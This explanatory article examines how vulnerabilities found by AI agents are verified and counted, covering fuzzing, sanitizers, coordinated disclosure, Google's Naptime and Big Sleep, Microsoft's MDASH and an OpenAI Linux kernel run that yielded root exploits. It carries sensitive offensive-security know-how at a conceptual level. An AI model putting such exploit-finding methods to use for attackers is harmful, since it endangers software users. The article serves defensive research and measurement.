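# Verifying and Counting AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities in Real Software

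## What a software vulnerability is and how one is reported

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone cross a security boundary the program should keep: read another user's data, log in without a password, run code on somebody else's machine. For decades people found such flaws themselves, with automated tools that they built and steered. Since 2024 systems built on large language models have joined them, and the numbers have grown quickly. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. (A maintainer is the person or team that decides what a piece of software accepts and fixes.)

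AI developers cite totals like this as evidence of what their systems can do. The strength of that evidence depends on what each item in the total represents, and therefore on how a suspicion about some code becomes a published flaw. That process predates language models, and most suspicions never lead to a published flaw.

### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes of memory for a username but doesn't check the length of the name it copies in. A 20-character name spills four bytes into the neighbouring memory. If the names come only from a file that the administrator writes, this is a bug that may occasionally crash the program, but it is not a vulnerability. If the names come from a login page open to the internet, the same code has a vulnerability, because a stranger can choose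 what is written there. For example, if the neighbouring memory records whether the user is an administrator, the stranger may be able to change that record.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

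Projects differ, though, on which bugs they treat as vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool and code library used in many other applications, publish a list of bugs that they do not count. The list includes small memory leaks, transfers that never end, faults in experimental features that are off by default, and anything in unreleased code. A crash that a malicious server can trigger usually does not qualify either, because such a server can already stall a transfer and because applications should be able to survive a crash. Another project might well treat the same crash as a vulnerability, since the CVE Program lists loss of availability as a security impact.

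A curl flaw found by Google's AI agent Big Sleep shows how small the difference can be between a flaw that counts as a vulnerability and one that does not. Websites store small pieces of data called cookies with the programs that visit them, and a site can mark a cookie as secure so that an unencrypted connection cannot replace it. According to curl's advisory, *CVE-2025-9086* (2025), a mistake in comparing cookie paths made curl read past the end of a one-byte block of memory. Depending on what lay next in memory, the program could crash or let the unencrypted site override the secure cookie. The maintainers class this as a vulnerability in curl's library but not in its command-line tool, although an attacker can trick the tool in the same way.

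### How people found flaws before language models

The oldest way to find a vulnerability is to read the code. A reviewer starts where outside data enters the program, follows it through each function that handles it, and asks what the programmer assumed and whether an attacker could break the assumption. This is slow and depends heavily on the reviewer, but it catches logic errors, such as a permission check that runs after the action it should guard.

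Static analysis automates part of code review by using a program to inspect source code without running it. Some analysers look for patterns of known mistakes, and others check whether untrusted data can reach a dangerous operation. An analyser can't determine exactly which paths the software will take in use, so it approximates, and a cautious approximation produces many false alarms.

Fuzzing means running a program on random or mutated inputs and watching for failures. The fuzzer starts with a few valid files or messages, flips bits, removes some pieces and inserts others, and runs the program on each result, often millions of times. Most modern fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches. When a mutated input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and mutates it further, so it can reach deeper code than it would through random mutation alone.

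However, many memory errors do not crash the program. A read one byte past the end of a block usually returns whatever byte is there, and the program carries on. Testers therefore pair fuzzers with sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler builds into a test version of the program to detect such errors as they happen. The best known, AddressSanitizer, surrounds blocks of memory with forbidden zones and puts freed memory off limits for a while. When the program first touches a forbidden zone, AddressSanitizer stops it and reports the line of code at fault. The tester then has an input that triggers the error and the place where it occurs. The checks slow the program down, so they seldom run in the version that users install.

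A fuzzer tests only the code its inputs reach, and a sanitizer recognises only the errors it has a check for. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for finding flaws in important software with restricted Claude models, describes a flaw that neither tool would catch. The flaw, in the cryptography library wolfSSL, let an attacker forge certificates and so pose as, say, a bank's website. Accepting a forged certificate need not break any rule about memory, so a sanitizer has nothing to detect.

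Neither kind of tool decides whether a failure matters. In *SoK*, a preprint survey of the evidence on language models in vulnerability research, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) observe that fuzzers and static analysers produce candidates in bulk, many of them false, so human experts still did the triage, proof and repair. Triage and proof establish whether a candidate is a real vulnerability.

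### The life of one report

There are dated records of how the cookie flaw was handled. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), a post on daniel.haxx.se, the blog of curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg, explains stage by stage the process the project followed at the time.

A finding begins as a candidate, a suspected vulnerability that nobody has yet checked. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines candidates in the company's own figures as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced. Someone then triages the candidate by checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. The best support is a proof of concept, an input or procedure that triggers the flaw. A careful finder does this checking before writing privately to the maintainer. For example, Big Sleep's report reached curl on 11 August 2025.

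The maintainers now triage the report again, and they alone decide whether the behaviour breaks something the project promises. In September 2025 curl's security team had seven members and was receiving three or four reports a week. It had received almost 600 over six years. The team quickly closed most of them as not being security problems, moved others to the public bug tracker as ordinary bugs, and accepted a small fraction as vulnerabilities.

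Once a report is accepted, the team and the reporter agree on a severity, work out a patch and write an advisory, a public notice that explains the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. The team rated the cookie flaw low severity. (CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later gave it 7.5 out of 10 on CVSS, a numerical severity scale that curl's maintainers reject.) On 5 September the team warned the operating-system distributors who package curl. On 10 September, thirty days after the report, it released the fixed version and the advisory.

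The flaw also needed a CVE identifier, the catalogue number others use to refer to it. Organisations called CVE numbering authorities issue these, and curl is one for its own software. According to curl's catalogue entry, *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025), the project reserved the number on 16 August, well before the fix was out, and published the record on 12 September. The entry credits Big Sleep with finding the flaw and Stenberg with fixing it.

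The published list of affected releases changed after publication. The advisory lists every release from 7.31.0 to 8.15.0, but the catalogue entry, last revised in September 2026, lists only four, starting with 8.13.0. Anyone who relied on the advisory to classify this as an old flaw that humans had missed for years would have reason to reconsider.

Not all reports take this route. curl now asks people to file low- and medium-severity problems in public from the start. Only two of about eighty confirmed vulnerabilities in the five or so years before Stenberg's post were rated above medium, so private handling should now be the exception there. Other maintainers ship a fix without publishing an advisory, so a search of public advisories will miss it.

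Across thousands of findings the stages thin out sharply. Anthropic publishes a count for each, covering findings of every severity from all its Claude models:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainer has replied | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

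The top figure is about sixty times the bottom one, and a journalist could describe either as the number of vulnerabilities AI had found. The rows are not all subsets of the rows above them, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went straight to maintainers without the outside firms' check. Anthropic warns that these may include false positives. A maintainer who replies to a report may not agree with it.

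### The 90-day convention

Keeping a report private protects users while the maintainer prepares a fix, but it also removes the pressure to prepare one. Coordinated disclosure, as now commonly practiced, is a compromise in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and waits a fixed period, usually 90 days, before publishing.

The deadline came out of frustration with slow fixes. Google's team of vulnerability researchers, Project Zero (2019), recounts that the company's researchers had let vendors choose the date for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. From the team's founding to July 2025, vendors met the deadline for 95.5% of the vulnerabilities it reported.

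Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives vendors 90 days to patch a reported flaw. If the vendor releases a patch in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. Otherwise, the team publishes on day 90, unless the vendor asks for an extension and can finish the patch within 14 more days. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the 90-day deadline is shortened to 7 days.

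How long a flaw can safely stay secret depends on how likely someone else is to find it. Lbath and colleagues point out that the convention is based on the assumption that discoveries are rare, and they cite an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when someone finds it. Project Zero was more concerned about rediscovery, and justified its deadline partly by evidence that attackers regularly find or buy the flaws that researchers report. Cheap automated searching would presumably strengthen Project Zero's argument, since many people can search the same code with similar models.

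The main reporters of AI-found flaws have adopted versions of these rules:

- Google reports through Big Sleep, a joint project of its AI laboratory DeepMind and Project Zero, and Willis (2025) announced that both would try naming the affected product within about a week of each report, long before releasing any details.
- Anthropic searches open-source code with its Claude models, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* combines the 90-day deadline with a usual wait of 45 days after a patch before full technical details appear.
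- OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reports flaws in other parties' software under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers analysis by AI agents as well as manual review.
- Independent firms such as XBOW, AISLE and depthfirst build their own security agents, and XBOW's had 886 closed reports on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne by about June 2025, of which Lbath and colleagues give 72% as genuine.

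Although the embargo is justified, it makes counts harder to check, because a developer can announce a total today while the details behind most of it stay private for months. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later confirm that the details match the fingerprint.

### Precision, recall and the missing answer key

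Precision and recall measure how well a search did. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, and recall is the share of all the vulnerabilities present that the search found. If a program contains 40 vulnerabilities and a system reports 20 findings, 15 of which are real, its precision is 15/20, or 75%, and its recall is 15/40, or 37.5%.

In real software, nobody has a list of all 40 flaws. Given enough time, someone can check each of the 20 reports, but the 25 missed flaws stay unknown until another search finds them, and even then nobody can tell how many remain. Lbath and colleagues grade systems by precision for this reason. Recall can be measured only when somebody knows the flaws beforehand, as when the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US research agency DARPA, planted vulnerabilities in open-source projects for the contestants to find.

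Developers often call precision the true-positive rate. Anthropic's is 94.2%, or 6,009 of the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed. Those findings are about a sixth of the candidates and probably not a random sample, because the company gives priority to the findings that look most severe. Precision also varies widely with the source of the reports. Lbath and colleagues collected confirmed shares ranging from about 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL.

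Real bug hunting is useful as an assessment, even though recall can't be measured, because nobody knows the answers in advance. A model may have seen the solution to a benchmark problem in its training data, but a zero-day has no published write-up to remember. Widely used code is also a demanding target, because experts and fuzzers have searched some of it for years, and the bugs they missed were presumably hard to find. A maintainer with no stake in the AI developer's reputation can judge the findings. Benchmarks mostly use old vulnerabilities that researchers have reproduced or new ones that they have planted. Lbath and colleagues argue that a high score on such a test does not prove that a model can succeed against real software, or show how much people helped.

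A benchmark has a fixed set of tasks and an answer key, and a bug hunt has neither. Every system that takes a benchmark can be tested on the same problems under the same conditions. In a bug hunt, the developer chooses which projects to search and how much computing to use, and once maintainers patch what one model found, the next model searches different code. When a model finds nothing, there is no answer key to show whether it searched badly or the code had nothing to find.

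## How Google's bug-hunting agents Naptime and Big Sleep work

Google's researchers tested their bug-hunting agent on a benchmark first and on real software a few months later. The agent is a language model that can call tools, read what they return and choose its next step. Anyone could rerun the benchmark and check the scores. The bugs it found in real software matter more to people who use that software, but outsiders can check much less about how Google found them.

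### Naptime's design

In mid-2023 Project Zero began building a framework to let a language model look for flaws the way the team's own researchers do. Glazunov and Brand (2024) published it in June 2024 as Project Naptime, named for the naps the team hoped to take while the model worked.

Glazunov and Brand were partly responding to CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark Meta had released earlier that year. In its memory-error tests, a model received the source code of a small artificial program and had to reply with one string of text that would make the program fail. The model could not run the program or write out any reasoning. Models scored poorly, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models, as they stood, were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand thought the task was unrealistically hard, because vulnerability research involves repeatedly making, testing and revising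 guesses.

Google's team built Naptime on five principles. The model should have room to reason at length, a way to interact with the program, and specialised tools. Software should be able to check every proposed solution with certainty, and the system should make many independent attempts. The team had hoped that a model would weigh several hypotheses within one run, but found this very inefficient and instead started a new run for each hypothesis. Automatic checking makes so many attempts practical because nobody has to read the wrong explanations from failed runs.

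The model works with four tools:

- The code browser shows the source of a named function or variable and lists the places that refer to it.
- The Python tool runs short scripts in a sealed-off environment, for calculations and for building inputs that need exact byte values.
- The debugger runs the target program on a chosen input and can pause it at a given line to show the values there. The team compiled the targets with AddressSanitizer, so that a small memory error would stop the program.
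- The reporter lets the model claim success or give up. After a claim of success, a separate controller checks that the program really crashes.

### Scores on CyberSecEval 2

Glazunov and Brand used two of the benchmark's categories. In the buffer-overflow tests, the model must overrun a block of memory so that the program prints a score it could not otherwise reach. In the memory-corruption tests, the model must crash the program. Glazunov and Brand ran the models without tools, as Meta had, and then inside Naptime with up to 16 steps per run. A perfect benchmark score is 1.

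| Test and model | One answer, no tools | Best of 20 answers, no tools | One Naptime run | Best of 20 Naptime runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Google's advertised improvement of "up to 20x" comes from dividing the 1.00 in the first row by the 0.05 that Meta had published for a single answer, so it compares many attempts with one. With equal attempts, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score about 35-fold for one attempt and fivefold for 20. The one-attempt ratio exceeds 20 because the model without Naptime scored even lower in Google's rerun than in Meta's paper. The larger models gained a lot from Naptime on the buffer-overflow tests by any of these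 comparisons. On the memory-corruption tests, most of the gain came from repeated attempts, and a single Naptime run with Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse than a single answer without tools.

The scores in the memory-corruption rows are corrected figures. GPT-4 Turbo first scored 0.76 in the last column. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some test programs contained a function that halted the program whenever it met a character other than a letter or digit, so a model could "crash" them with almost any odd input. With that shortcut removed, the score fell to 0.55. The controller had correctly reported every crash, but some crashes were unrelated to the memory error in the test.

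The wording of the task also affected scores. Meta's instructions did not tell the model that it had to exploit a vulnerability. When the researchers added a sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 on the buffer-overflow tests over 20 runs. Small models also struggled to chain the tools together reliably, which meant requesting the right code, writing a working script, running the target and reporting the result in one run.

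Glazunov and Brand thought the tools would have to improve substantially before they affected the daily work of security researchers. Every benchmark program contains a bug, and the model always reaches it by the same simple route, while much of a researcher's work on real software is deciding where to look and working out what an attacker could control.

### Big Sleep's first find

Within a few months the project became Big Sleep, with Google DeepMind as a partner. Its first real target was SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. Google Project Zero published an unusually detailed account of the search, including excerpts from the agent's log.

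The team had the agent look for bugs in SQLite through variant analysis rather than an open-ended search. Variant analysis starts from an already fixed bug and looks for similar ones that the fix missed. Attackers keep finding such variants by hand, and fuzzers evidently don't catch them all. The method also suits a language model, because the earlier fix gives it a specific theory to test.

The researchers collected recent commits (recorded code changes) to SQLite and removed those that were trivial or changed only documentation. They gave the agent each remaining commit's description and changed lines, and asked it to check the current code for related problems. They did not report how many commits they tried or how many runs found nothing.

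The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large change to how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables, which get their rows from code on request. From this change, the agent vaguely suspected that SQLite might mishandle some of the conditions a query can impose on such tables. It adapted the test that SQLite's developers had included with the change and ran it in the debugger. The test failed because it needed an extension that the team's copy of SQLite didn't have.

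The agent next searched the source for available virtual tables. It chose generate_series, which produces sequences of numbers, and wrote queries that used it. One query triggered a bug that crashed the program, though the bug was slightly different from the one the agent was looking for.

The agent's explanation became much more precise once it had a crash to examine. SQLite refers to columns by number but uses −1 for the row's built-in identifier. One function used the column number to calculate a position in a small array without accounting for −1, so the result could be negative. The team had given the agent a debug build, in which an assertion (a check that stops the program when it meets an impossible value) caught the error.

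Release builds leave that assertion out. When the researchers tested one, the program wrote to memory just before the start of the array. This is a stack buffer underflow (the stack is the memory where running functions keep their working data). The write damaged a pointer, a stored memory address, that the program was about to use. The researchers called the result likely exploitable and noted that the behaviour depends on the compiler and its settings.

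The researchers reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. The flaw had not yet appeared in an official release, so it never put ordinary users at risk. Under curl's rules, which exclude anything in unreleased code, Big Sleep's first find would count as a bug, not a vulnerability.

### Why fuzzers had missed it

SQLite's developers and Google had both been fuzzing the program for years, and the query that triggered the crash was short, so the researchers looked into why no fuzzer had produced it.

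The immediate reason fuzzing missed the bug was configuration. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, ran a version of SQLite without the generate_series extension. Another fuzzing setup contained an older copy of the function that predated the error. A third configuration, for a fuzzer called AFL, covered the program the agent had tested, but apparently few people used it.

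The team then checked that AFL's starting inputs contained the relevant keywords and ran the fuzzer for 150 CPU-hours, but it did not find the flaw. Adding the keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary did not solve the problem. AFL seemed likely to find the flaw quickly only if it started from a query very close to the right one. Code coverage was a poor guide, presumably because many harmless queries run the same lines of code, so reaching those lines does not help the fuzzer find the value it still needs.

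AFL is badly suited to a language like SQL because most random edits produce a query that SQLite rejects immediately. The researchers acknowledged this and thought a fuzzer written for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. The find is good evidence that Big Sleep could cover a gap in SQLite's existing tests, but weaker evidence that it could find bugs a well-targeted fuzzer couldn't. The flaw also hadn't survived years of scrutiny, because it was too new to have been in a release.

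### The claim to be first

The team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown "exploitable memory-safety issue" in widely used real software. The claim is narrow, and each qualifier excludes some earlier or rival result.

The word "exploitable" in Google's claim excludes an SQLite flaw found earlier in 2024 by the system of Team Atlanta, a competitor in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Google's researchers say that discovery inspired them to choose SQLite too. Team Atlanta's flaw was a null-pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use an address that points nowhere and usually crashes. Big Sleep's flaw damages a pointer, which gives an attacker more to work with than a crash, so the distinction is reasonable. But Google's researchers published no working attack, and in their own analysis they described the flaw only as "likely exploitable".

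The term "memory-safety" excludes other kinds of flaw. Google acknowledged that other AI tools had already found some of these, according to ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*. Lbath and colleagues, for instance, list Vulnhuntr, which the security company Protect AI released in October 2024, alongside Big Sleep among the first agents to find zero-days that received CVE identifiers. The term "agent" excludes most of the security work that language models did that year, which was performing single steps in procedures that people had designed, such as writing the code that feeds a fuzzer's inputs to a program.

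None of these examples contradicts Google's full sentence, but the shorter claim that Big Sleep was the first AI system to find an unknown vulnerability in real software would be false by Google's own account. IT Brew (2024) omitted the qualifiers when it reported that Big Sleep had found a previously unknown vulnerability and that the company considered the discovery a first.

### CVE-2025-6965 and the tip from threat intelligence

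In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, announced on 15 July that Big Sleep had discovered a critical flaw in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965, that had been known only to attackers, who were about to use it. Walker believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent "to directly foil efforts to exploit a vulnerability in the wild".

Big Sleep started from clues supplied by Google's threat-intelligence group, which tracks hackers. A Google spokesperson gave the fullest explanation in The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. The group had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not tell what the flaw was. It passed these limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Google would not say who the attackers were or what the clues were.

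Joyce (2025), who heads Google's threat-intelligence group, writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to go through two versions of the source code and spot the vulnerability by hand. Her remark suggests that the agent had a fairly narrow place to search, although how narrow depends on clues that Google has kept private. In this case, people chose the right program to search and knew that it contained a serious flaw. That is a large part of the work that Glazunov and Brand had said their benchmark left out.

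Google's entry in the public catalogue divides the credit differently from Walker's announcement. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), a Luxembourg security centre's copy of the entry, credits Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". The entry for the curl cookie flaw credits Big Sleep alone. Someone counting AI-found vulnerabilities would have to decide whether to count the two in the same way.

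The flaw is an integer truncation, which happens when a program puts a number into a space too small to hold it. Coopersmith (2025), in *SQLite*, a message to a security mailing list, reports that SQLite's developers fixed it in version 3.50.2 on 28 June. They say that an attacker who can insert arbitrary SQL into an application might make SQLite read past the end of an array. They would not count a crash alone as a new vulnerability, because they hold that anyone who can run arbitrary SQL can already disrupt the service.

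Sources also disagree on whether the flaw was "critical". Google gave it a CVSS score of 7.2, which is in the high band, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), a listing by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows a critical score of 9.8 under an older version of the scale. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* rates the flaw "Important rather than Critical", because an attacker needs to build complex queries and get them to SQLite in a particular way.

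The only evidence that Google foiled an attack is its own statement. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), a log of changes to the catalogue entry, shows an assessment from the day of the announcement that lists exploitation as "none". This is consistent with Google having acted in time, but equally with the attackers having been further from ready than Google believed. The catalogue entry can't settle which is true, because Google wrote it. SQLite's developers say that they don't write such entries, that outsiders often write them without consulting the developers, and that the entries often contain errors. The fix does confirm that the flaw existed.

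### Twenty findings and an expert's check

In August 2025 Google went from announcing single Big Sleep finds to announcing a batch. Heather Adkins, a vice-president for security engineering, said the company had reported the "first 20 vulnerabilities" from the system, as quoted in TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*. A public list sorted them into high, medium and low impact. Her colleague Royal Hansen said they came from a large-scale run of Big Sleep, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*.

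The word "first" is again imprecise, because the first 20 flaws apparently left out the two finds that had made Big Sleep known. iTnews reported that maintainers had not yet fixed the 20 flaws, whereas SQLite's developers had fixed the 2024 flaw long before and CVE-2025-6965 recently. If the report is right, readers also had only Google's judgement at that point that the 20 flaws were real and correctly rated.

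A human expert checked each of the agent's findings before Google reported it, company spokesperson Kimberly Samra told TechCrunch, in a report reprinted by Ammon News as *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*. She said the agent had found and reproduced every flaw without human intervention, and the check was meant to keep the reports accurate and useful. The flawed software included FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, and the image-editing suite ImageMagick.

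Both halves of Samra's statement can be true, but they don't show how much work the expert had to do. An agent that produced 20 real flaws and no false ones would lead to the same announcement as one that produced 20 real flaws among 2,000 false ones, though the second would need far more work from the expert. Samra did not say how many candidates the expert had rejected.

### What the public tracker leaves out

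The list of 20 reports has grown into a tracker with 87. Big Sleep added the other 67 in about fifteen months, or between four and five a month. Lbath and colleagues, whose survey comes partly from the US standards agency NIST, found that maintainers had fixed 82 of the 87 (94%) by 31 October 2026, a far higher rate than for programmes that send maintainers reports in bulk. Google's total is small, however, and Anthropic's was nearly sixty times as large by early November.

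A public tracker is more useful than a bare total because outsiders can check individual entries. Someone who doubts that the curl cookie flaw was real can read the maintainers' advisory and inspect the fix. If a report that Google listed while its details were still secret later turns out to be trivial or mistaken, the company cannot remove it without someone noticing.

But a list of reports leaves out candidates that an expert rejected beforehand. The 94% is therefore a fix rate for findings that had already passed human review, and is weak evidence of the agent's own precision. The list also omits the projects where Big Sleep found nothing and the cost of the searches. Google might have examined a hundred projects or several thousand to find the 87 flaws it reported. Lbath and colleagues advise anyone who uses such systems to publish the number of targets and reports behind each result,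 which would remove some of this uncertainty.

The other five reports are ambiguous too, because the survey's figures separate only fixed from not fixed. Google Project Zero (2025) keeps a list of its own reports that treats "Working as Intended" and "Won't Fix" as separate outcomes. That distinction matters for judging the finder because a maintainer who hasn't yet fixed a flaw may still agree that it is real, but one who says the software is working as intended has rejected the report.

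The total may also be too low as a measure of Big Sleep's output. Lbath and colleagues classify the 87 as reports to outside maintainers, but Walker indicated that Google uses the system on its own products too. Flaws that Google finds and fixes in its own code need not appear on a public list of this kind.

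## Proving a candidate bug before anyone is told

Google had one expert check the 20 findings in Big Sleep's first batch, but larger searches produce far too many candidates for one person to check. In October 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system behind Android phones and most cloud servers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, the model's agents found 2,308 suspected flaws within 12 hours. In 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, an ImageMagick maintainer says that reading and understanding one security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, one person would need 29 to 58 working weeks just to read and understand OpenAI's candidates.

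Developers therefore put automatic checks between the search and the human reviewers. Any such check can pass a false candidate, which wastes a maintainer's time and may inflate a published total. It can also reject a real flaw, which then stays in the software, usually without anyone learning of the mistake.

### A second model's opinion

The check that takes the least work is to ask another model whether the candidate bug is real. Nobody has to run the program, so this check can be used on any kind of flaw, including those that no testing tool can detect.

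Microsoft built this check into MDASH, its multi-model agentic scanning harness (a harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits the work and filters the results). The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that "auditor" agents flag suspicious code and "debater" agents then try to refute the findings. Microsoft treats a failed refutation as evidence that the finding is real. The system then groups equivalent findings that survive, and other agents try to prove that each flaw exists.

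The strength of that evidence depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose an auditor flags 100 candidates, of which 20 are real, and a debater fails to refute 18 of the real ones and 24 of the false ones. The share of real findings rises from 20% to 18/42, or 43%. A second debater with the same error rates but independent errors would leave about 16 real findings and 7 false ones, raising the share to roughly 70%. If the second debater makes exactly the same errors as the first, it passes the same 42 findings and the share stays at 43%. Models trained on similar data probably share many misreadings. For example, both may overlook a function elsewhere in the program that already limits the length of the input.

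Microsoft tested the full MDASH system on StorageDrive, a private Windows driver in which its staff had planted 21 flaws. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s agentic security system found four critical Windows RCE flaws* (2026) reports that MDASH found all 21 and raised no false alarms. The models could hardly have memorised the answers, because Microsoft had never released the code. But 21 findings is a small sample. Even if StorageDrive were typical of real software, a system with a long-run precision of 87% would have about a 5% chance of getting all 21 right. StorageDrive probably isn't typical, since Microsoft uses it to interview security researchers and someone chose its flaws deliberately.

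Microsoft announced that MDASH had found 16 vulnerabilities in Windows itself. The iTnews article *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* notes that the company published neither a false-positive rate nor the number of candidates from which the 16 came.

### Why a real crash may not be a vulnerability

Running the program gives firmer evidence of a bug than an opinion does, because a persuasive but mistaken explanation won't produce a crash. If an input makes AddressSanitizer stop the program, the memory error happened, and anyone with the same build can reproduce it.

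But a sanitizer doesn't show whether the error matters. That depends partly on who can supply the input, as with the username that only an administrator could set. Many operations in the Linux kernel are open only to root, the administrator account with full control of the machine, so a crash that only root can trigger normally gives an attacker nothing.

Sometimes the mistake is in the test. To check a code library, an agent usually writes a small program that calls one of the library's functions directly. Suppose the documentation requires the caller to provide at least 64 bytes of space, and the agent's program provides 16. The function writes past the end and the sanitizer correctly reports an overflow, but the agent's program caused it. An application that follows the documentation will never trigger this crash. A model can easily mistake it for a bug in the library, because the sanitizer's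 report names a line there.

A crash can also be unrelated to the suspected flaw. In Naptime's benchmark, for example, some test programs halted on any unusual character.

Organisations that receive vulnerability reports have started asking for more than a description. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* says the Linux kernel's rules for AI-found bugs require a verified reproducer, meaning a tested way to trigger the bug. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) says GitHub's bug bounty programme goes further and now asks for a working proof of concept that demonstrates a concrete security impact. If an agent causes a crash by misusing a library function, the crash could satisfy the kernel's requirement because it is repeatable, but it shouldn't satisfy GitHub's.

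### Flaws in program logic

Sanitizers work on very different programs because no program should touch memory outside the blocks it has set aside. No comparable rule covers program logic. Suppose a billing website lets any logged-in customer open any invoice by changing the number in the page's address. Nothing crashes, and the site returns a well-formed page. This is a serious vulnerability if invoices are private, but a city that publishes its spending may intend the same behaviour on its site.

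To prove such a flaw automatically, someone must first write down what the program should do. A tester could create two customer accounts, put a secret word in one customer's invoice, and count a success only when an agent logged in as the other customer retrieves the word. Software can check this with certainty, but the test covers only the rule the tester thought of. The wolfSSL flaw, which let an attacker forge certificates, is easier to check because the rule is well known. A cryptography library should reject a forged certificate, so a test can submit one and check whether the library accepts it.

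When several programs implement the same standard, a tester can also give them the same input and compare the results. If one library accepts a certificate and another rejects it, at least one of them is probably wrong. Someone still has to work out which, and the comparison can't reveal a mistake that both libraries share.

A model can propose the missing rule by reading the documentation and the surrounding code. The test is then only as good as the model's guess about what the developers intended, so it again relies on the model's opinion. In Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026), the security-testing company Synack warns that automated scanning can miss logic flaws. Synack sells testing by people, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the difficulty is real. A pipeline that reports only what it can prove automatically will probably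 report many memory errors and few logic flaws, regardless of how common each is in the software.

### OpenAI's Linux kernel run

OpenAI's run looked mainly for local privilege escalation flaws, which let an ordinary user of a Linux machine become root without permission. They are called "local" because the attacker needs an account on the machine first. These flaws are unusually easy to check. An exploit (a working attack) that starts in an ordinary account and ends with root's powers has crossed a security boundary, and software can confirm this by checking which account the exploit is running under.

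ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, lists five stages in the pipeline: choosing targets, testing candidates in isolated environments, assessing exploitability, writing patches and human review. Agents first selected the security-relevant parts of the kernel that users with few privileges can reach. This left 5,034 targets containing about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the code. The selection also screened out early any crashes that only root can cause, but it meant ignoring any flaws in the other 93%.

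| Stage | Number | Share of previous row | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code targets | 5,034 | – | Pieces of the kernel chosen for audit |
| Candidates | 2,308 | not a share | Suspected flaws reported by agents |
| Reproduced | 1,724 | 74.7% | Candidates that agents managed to trigger |
| Root exploits | 1,169 | 67.8% | Working attacks that turn an ordinary user into root |
| Distinct flaws | 948 | 81.1% | Underlying flaws, after grouping the exploits |

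The agents reported 2,308 candidates across 5,034 targets, an average of 0.46 per target. The lower number doesn't represent a loss, because a target can produce several candidates or none.

In the next stage, triage agents tried to trigger each candidate inside an isolated virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A tester can reset a virtual machine to a known state before each attempt. Without a reset, an earlier attempt could have switched off a protection or left behind a file that makes the next one succeed. This stage took 30 hours and removed 584 candidates, or 25.3%.

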